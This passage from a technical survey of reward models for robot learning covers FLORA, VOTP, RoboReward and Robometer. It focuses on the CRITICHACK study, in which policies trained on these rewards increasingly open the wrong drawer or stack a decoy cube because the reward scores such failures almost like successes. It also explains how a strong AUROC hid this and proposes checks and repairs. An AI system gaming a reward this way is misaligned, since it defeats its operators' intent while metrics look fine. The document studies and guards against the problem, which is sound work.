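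where $R_t$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ slightly discounts the future. Xu and colleagues calculate the milestone bonus so that the added terms leave the best policy unchanged and only help the robot find it sooner.

The tests on eight simulated tasks measure how well each reward ranked successful, partly successful and random runs, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The comparison, ReWiND-CT, is a reward network trained on the same demonstrations plus a large collection of robot videos. The last two columns show how many of 20 attempts to open a box succeeded after a real robot arm had practised for 30 minutes in changed conditions.

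| Change | Ranking, FLORA | Ranking, ReWiND-CT | Real arm, FLORA | Real arm, ReWiND-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Position | 0.57 | 0.40 | 20 and 19 | 10 and 0 |
| Viewpoint | 0.67 | 0.41 | 15 | 2 |
| Object | 0.53 | 0.45 | 18 and 17 | 0 and 0 |

(Where there are two numbers, the researchers tried two positions or two new boxes.) The results on the real arm are impressive, since the new boxes differed in colour, texture and size. In simulation, however, changing the object lowered FLORA's ranking score from 0.80 to 0.53, even though colour is not an input to the reward. The test changed colour and size together, so size may be responsible. Colour may also matter indirectly, because the network that finds the object in the first frame relies on its appearance. If the network finds the wrong object, the reward will track that object instead.

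Removing colour from the input did not by itself make the rewards reliable. When Xu and colleagues replaced the written program with a neural network that received the same tracked points, the ranking score fell from 0.80 to 0.60, even without any change in conditions. The demonstrations also have to be varied. On one task, the ranking score in new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the possible positions.

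This input contains too little information for the person who stacks plates by colour. Suppose that in the demonstrations, plates 1 and 2 go in one stack because they are red, and plates 3 and 4 go in another because they are blue. The next day, plates 1 and 3 are the red ones. If the robot repeats the same movements, the tracked points and the progress score are the same as before, even though each stack now mixes red and blue.

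The success signal $R_t$ could still enforce the preference, since in the real experiments it comes from a separate classifier. If that classifier labelled mixed stacks as failures, the best policy would still sort by colour, but the progress score would not help the robot find it. Someone could also reintroduce colour by marking "the red plates" as a region at the start, but they would have to know about the preference before the robot started learning.

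## Large pretrained reward models and the wrong object

One person's comparisons may never include a large blue box, but a million robot videos from other people's laboratories and kitchens probably do. A reward model pretrained on those videos might already have learned to separate size from colour. A new user would then need only a handful of comparisons, or a sentence telling the robot what to do.

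### Copying ten preferences onto thousands of clips

Luu and colleagues get this kind of head start from S3D, a video network that learned from a large collection of clips of everyday human activities. Their method, VOTP (Video-based Optimal Transport Preference), copies a person's few preferences onto unlabelled clips with similar S3D vectors:

1. Optimal transport matches the labelled clips to two unlabelled ones, $a$ and $b$. (RAPL matches the frames of two videos, whereas here each clip is one item.) The entry $\mu_{wa}$ of the transport plan is the weight that labelled clip $w$ sends to $a$.
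2. The program adds up a score over all labelled pairs, where $w$ is the winner and $l$ the loser:

$$S(a, b) = \sum_{(w,\,l)} \big(\mu_{wa}\,\mu_{lb} - \mu_{wb}\,\mu_{la}\big).$$

3. It divides the score by the largest possible value. If the result is far enough from zero, the pair gets a label, with $a$ as the winner if the score is positive and $b$ if it is negative. Otherwise the program discards the pair.
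4. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the person's labels and the copied ones together.

Suppose there is one labelled pair, and each clip has weight 0.5. If the winner sends 0.4 to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$, and the loser does the reverse, the score is $0.16 - 0.01 = 0.15$. Dividing by the largest possible score, 0.25, gives 0.6. The threshold in the manipulation tasks was between 0.35 and 0.45, so the pair $(a, b)$ would get a label. If the split were 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the result would be only 0.2, and the program would discard the pair.

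With ten labelled pairs, the copied labels agreed with the true reward on 93% of pairs in a door-opening task and 97% in a drawer-opening task, but only 67% in a task where the robot had to sweep a puck into a hole.

In the test of visual changes on the door and drawer tasks, average success ranged from 73.6% with a video in the background to 81.6% with the light moved, compared with 77.6% without changes. The training algorithm stays close to recorded behaviour that is already fairly good, so it succeeded about 60% of the time even with a reward of zero everywhere. The learned reward therefore added about 17 percentage points without visual changes and 13 to 21 with them, which is still a good result.

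The test is easier than it looks, partly because the changes were unrelated to the preferences. The labelled clips also all keep their original look, so a strange background may move an unlabelled clip away from every labelled clip by about the same amount. Adding a constant to all of a clip's matching costs doesn't change the best transport plan.

Confounded data would be harder to label correctly. Suppose the labelled winner is a good run with a red box and the loser is a bad run with a blue one. The unlabelled pair is a good run with a blue box and a bad run with a red one. If S3D puts clips 1 apart for a difference in behaviour and 2 apart for a difference in colour, matching by colour pairs clips that are 1 apart, while matching by behaviour pairs clips that are 2 apart. The plan with the smaller total distance matches by colour, so the bad run gets the winning label. In the simulated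 experiments, the reward model took positions as input instead of images, so it couldn't have learned to value red directly, but it would still have learned from the wrong labels.

### Reward models that take an instruction

Other researchers train one large network to score any robot video against a written instruction, without using the user's comparisons. Two recent examples, RoboReward and Robometer, start from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together).

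Such a model is hard to train partly because most robot videos show a robot succeeding. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove becomes a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove" and partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf". *RoboReward* also cuts successful videos short. Language and vision-language models write the new instructions, and a final check removes doubtful examples. The resulting dataset has 45,072 training examples, scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

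The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.665 points on 2,831 human-verified test examples. This was the smallest error of the 22 models compared, which included general-purpose models from 2025 such as GPT-5 mini (0.691). Without the artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

The authors then trained a real arm with three different sources of reward:

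| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a network partly on comparisons between videos. Its dataset contains more than a million videos of 21 kinds of robot, along with some of people. Each training example has an instruction and two videos, each shortened to eight frames. The network predicts which video carries out the instruction better, how far the first video has progressed at each frame, and whether it has succeeded. In a successful demonstration, the progress target rises steadily from 0 to 1. Many failed attempts have no progress labels, but the network can still learn from them by comparing them with successes.

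The training program makes the comparisons itself by pairing a better attempt with a worse one at the same task, a video of the requested task with a video of a different task, and a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. When the first video shows a task other than the requested one, its progress target is 0 throughout.

On new videos from three institutions, Robometer's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts, compared with 0.50 for the better RoboReward model. Without the comparisons, a version trained only on progress labels reached 0.31. On a real robot arm, Robometer's reward raised success from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving the maximum score for an unrelated action, such as picking up the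 wrong object.

Robometer's training on different tasks is meant to prevent this mistake, but two instructions drawn from a million videos will seldom differ only in which drawer the robot should open. A network can get most such comparisons right by recognising the scene or the kind of movement. RoboReward's altered instructions are closer to what is needed because the video stays the same and only the instruction changes. However, a network will learn to tell two drawers apart from them only if enough of them specify another drawer in the same cabinet.

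A vision-language model can also replace the person in the standard pipeline and compare pairs of images or clips. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, by then an older model, chose correctly in 70% to 91% of cases, depending on the task. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) roughly halved the human labels they needed by sending a person only some of the uncertain pairs. But their program accepts the vision-language model's label when the reward model agrees with it, so the person would never see an error that both models make.

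### Opening the wrong drawer

In a wrong-object failure, a robot performs the requested action on another object. For example, a robot asked to open the middle drawer might open the upper one, getting most of the task right by finding a handle, gripping it and pulling. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this failure in detail in *CRITICHACK*. They trained robot policies on scores from two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward, and checked what the robots did against the simulator's own records, which the reward models could not access.

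In the drawer task, the robot succeeds if it opens the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. A run counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 millimetres further out. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Most of the remaining runs achieved little.

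Each training run then used 5,040 practice episodes. As a control, some policies learned from the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer opened. The researchers later ran policies from three training runs per reward on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, totaling 120 trials per reward.

| Reward used in training | Success in simulation, change in points | Wrong-object failures in simulation, change in points | Success on the real arm | Wrong-object failures on the real arm |
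|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | – | – |

In simulation, both successes and wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs. In the control, the same practice with the completion signal left wrong-object failures almost unchanged, so practice simply making a robot pull harder on everything cannot explain the increase. On the real arm, the gap between Robometer and the completion signal was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

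Liang and colleagues normally use Robometer slightly differently. Their robots lose a point for every time step, receive a score for progress, and stop when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. When Luo and colleagues trained on this reward, wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 percentage points and successes by 5.7. In a separate set of 4,464 drawer runs, 89% of wrong-object failures met the stopping condition, compared with only 73% of successes. The failures also met it sooner, at step 236 on average rather than step 295, so pulling the wrong drawer reduced the points lost for time.

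### Why success and failure rise together

In this experiment, Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61, so it didn't rate the wrong drawer higher. Training made those failures more common because most of the other runs scored much lower.

The mathematics is simplest for training that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy. Let $p^0_i$ be the probability of run $i$ under the starting policy and $r_i$ its reward. Training chooses new probabilities $p_i$ to maximise

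$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p^0_i}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of change. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the best solution a small increase in any $p_i$ brings the same benefit. This means that $r_i - \beta \ln(p_i / p^0_i)$ is the same for every run. Solving for $p_i$ gives

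$$p_i = \frac{p^0_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p^0_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Training multiplies the old probability of each run by the exponential of its reward and then rescales. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so

$$\frac{p_i}{p^0_i} \approx 1 + \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the starting policy. A run becomes more common if it scores above the average, whether or not a success would have scored higher still.

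The drawer task provides the numbers for an example. Take a policy with 17% successes, 14% wrong-object failures and 69% other failures. Robometer's average over all runs was 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every run of a given type gets that type's average score, the formula gives these results:

| Price of change, $\beta$ | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
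|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

With $\beta = 0.5$, successes rise by 12 points and wrong-object failures by 9, fairly close to the measured 10.2 and 10.9. Successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, so they eventually replace those too, but only after the other failures have almost disappeared. The robots in the experiment were far from that stage.

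If the 0.64 and 0.61 were swapped, the result for $\beta = 0.5$ would be similar, with both outcomes becoming more common. But at $\beta = 0.01$, wrong-object failures would make up 94% of runs and successes only 6%. Luo and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in a smaller experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that steered an otherwise unchanged policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

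Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because runs of the same type get different scores and a neural network can learn movements that the starting policy never made. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 recorded runs using each run's actual score, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Over eight training runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

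### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

A careful engineer would probably test Robometer before using it. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures, which looks good, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

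The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, and wrong-object failures were only 72 of the 424. Against the other 352, the AUROC was 0.914, so

$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

If every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the first term would have been zero, but the overall figure would still have been 0.76. After training, the engineer would see the success rate rise and might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

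Earlier sections gave other evidence that accuracy can mislead. In the RoboReward paper, however, Lee and colleagues compared several versions of a reward model in simulation and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the success of the policy it trained. Both findings can be true. A model with fewer errors of every kind should usually train a better policy, and success did rise in the drawer task. But success rates don't measure what the robot does when it fails, and which failures get high scores can't be seen from an average error rate.

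### Stacking the cube in the right place

The stacking task adds colour: the robot must put a bright red cube, not a decoy cube, on a wooden block. The decoy is either blue or near-red, a shade nine tenths of the way from blue to the target's red. The starting policy was trained on 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It mostly chose by position, often picking up whichever cube was in the usual place.

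Call the two positions A and B. The table shows Robometer's average scores for completed stacks when the decoy was near-red:

| Cube on the block | Picked up from A | Picked up from B |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Picking up the correct cube raises the score in both positions, but by at most 0.06. Picking up a cube from B instead of A raises it by at least 0.15. Position is a nuisance feature here because the instruction doesn't mention it, yet it affects the score more than the colour specified in the instruction.

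A wrong stack in this task mostly takes the place of a correct one, because the policy has to choose one position or the other. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores of those two outcomes and made a prediction for each of three arrangements before any training:

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Target at A, near-red decoy at B | Increase | 20% → 69% |
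| Target at B, near-red decoy at A | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target at A, decoy at B either near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks, so the task itself was learnable.

The third arrangement shows how one decoy can affect the result for another. Robometer gave a stack of the blue cube only 0.12 or 0.17, so it could distinguish blue from red. The policy chose one position for both kinds of decoy, and the low scores for blue cubes at B made A the better choice overall. Wrong stacks of the near-red cube then disappeared too. Always reaching for A would have been enough to produce this result, so it doesn't show that the policy had learned to look for red.

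Which decoy colour leads to more wrong stacks also depends on the reward model. The smaller experiment included LIV, which scores how well the final image matches the instruction. Training on LIV increased wrong stacks in all four runs when the decoy was blue and in none when it was near-red. With Robometer, wrong stacks increased in two of five runs with the near-red decoy and in none with the blue one. Testing a reward model with only one decoy colour could therefore miss the problem.

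### A check before training

Since the reweighting rule needs only the starting policy's runs, it can serve as a test before anyone trains on a reward:

1. Run the starting policy, between 120 and 512 times in these experiments.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can do this automatically, or a person can watch the videos.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
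4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the runs they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The last step requires some understanding of the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other run, so its score is compared with the overall average (0.61 against 0.32). In the stacking task, wrong stacks are compared with correct ones. When the target was at B, wrong stacks scored 0.52 and the average run scored 0.34, so using the overall average would have given a false alarm. Correct stacks scored 0.73, and training eliminated the wrong ones.

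The check was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It was also correct for videos from the real arm, where Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall. The main limitation is that somebody has to think of the failure first. A check for wrong drawers would not reveal that a reward model also gives high scores to crushed bags of chips, and no check of this kind can detect a failure that the starting policy never produces.

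### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward without retraining Robometer. After each practice run, the program uses the simulator's record of the eight frames that Robometer will score. It moves everything except the robot and the named object back to its starting place, then renders the frames again. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer by mistake, the new images show the arm in the same position but the drawer back in its starting place. Robometer then scores these images with the original instruction.

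This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the completion signal. On the real arm, the wrong-object rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

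Simply rendering the scene a second time without moving anything did not help, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. Some simpler repairs failed:

- Luo and colleagues gave a reward of zero whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful runs had also nudged another drawer that far, and training reduced the number of successes to 25.
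- They also scored each video under both "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer" and subtracted one score from the other. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes most of the time.

The repair needs no labels for success or failure, but it requires someone to specify in advance which object in the simulator an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" refers to. It also requires the position of every object at every scored moment and the ability to redraw the scene. A robot practising in a real kitchen has none of this, and the policies in the hardware test were trained entirely in simulation.

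Putting objects back can also hide things the user cares about. If the instruction for the tabletop task with prisms and cubes named only the prisms, the program would put every cube back before scoring, so a robot that scattered the cubes would look as careful as one that didn't touch them.

### Ignoring the named object and following a nuisance colour

Luo and colleagues tested whether the word "middle" affected Robometer's scores by keeping the drawer videos the same and changing the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell to about 0.01 or 0.02, so the general kind of task did affect them. But with "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening scored 0.75, while videos of the top drawer opening scored 0.60. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer higher, but by a smaller margin, 4.91 to 4.83 out of 5. Its altered training instructions had evidently not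 taught it to tell these drawers apart.

Rewarding the wrong object is a different error from following a nuisance colour. A good reward should respond to what the user values and stay the same when only a nuisance changes. A reward that treats all drawers alike ignores which drawer the user wants, but its score might stay the same if someone painted the cabinet green. A reward with a bonus for red would change with a nuisance colour, even if it always distinguished the middle drawer from the upper one. In the stacking task, colour isn't a nuisance because the instruction asks for the bright red cube, so training a reward to ignore colour would make that task impossible.

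The two errors can produce the same behaviour. In Hwang and colleagues' colour-swapped test, a reward based on the colour red would favour the smaller cube over the larger one. A robot trained on that reward would pick up the wrong object because of a nuisance colour.

A reward model needs one test for whether its reward follows colour and another for whether it follows the instruction. The first repaints the requested object while keeping its movement the same. The second compares the same action on two objects in the same scene, under an instruction that names one of them. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the second kind to the training data for reward models.

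The two problems also need different repairs. Putting the other objects back does not remove a bonus for red on the object the robot was asked to move. Repainting objects at random during training would discourage that bonus, but it would not teach a reward model which drawer is the middle one.
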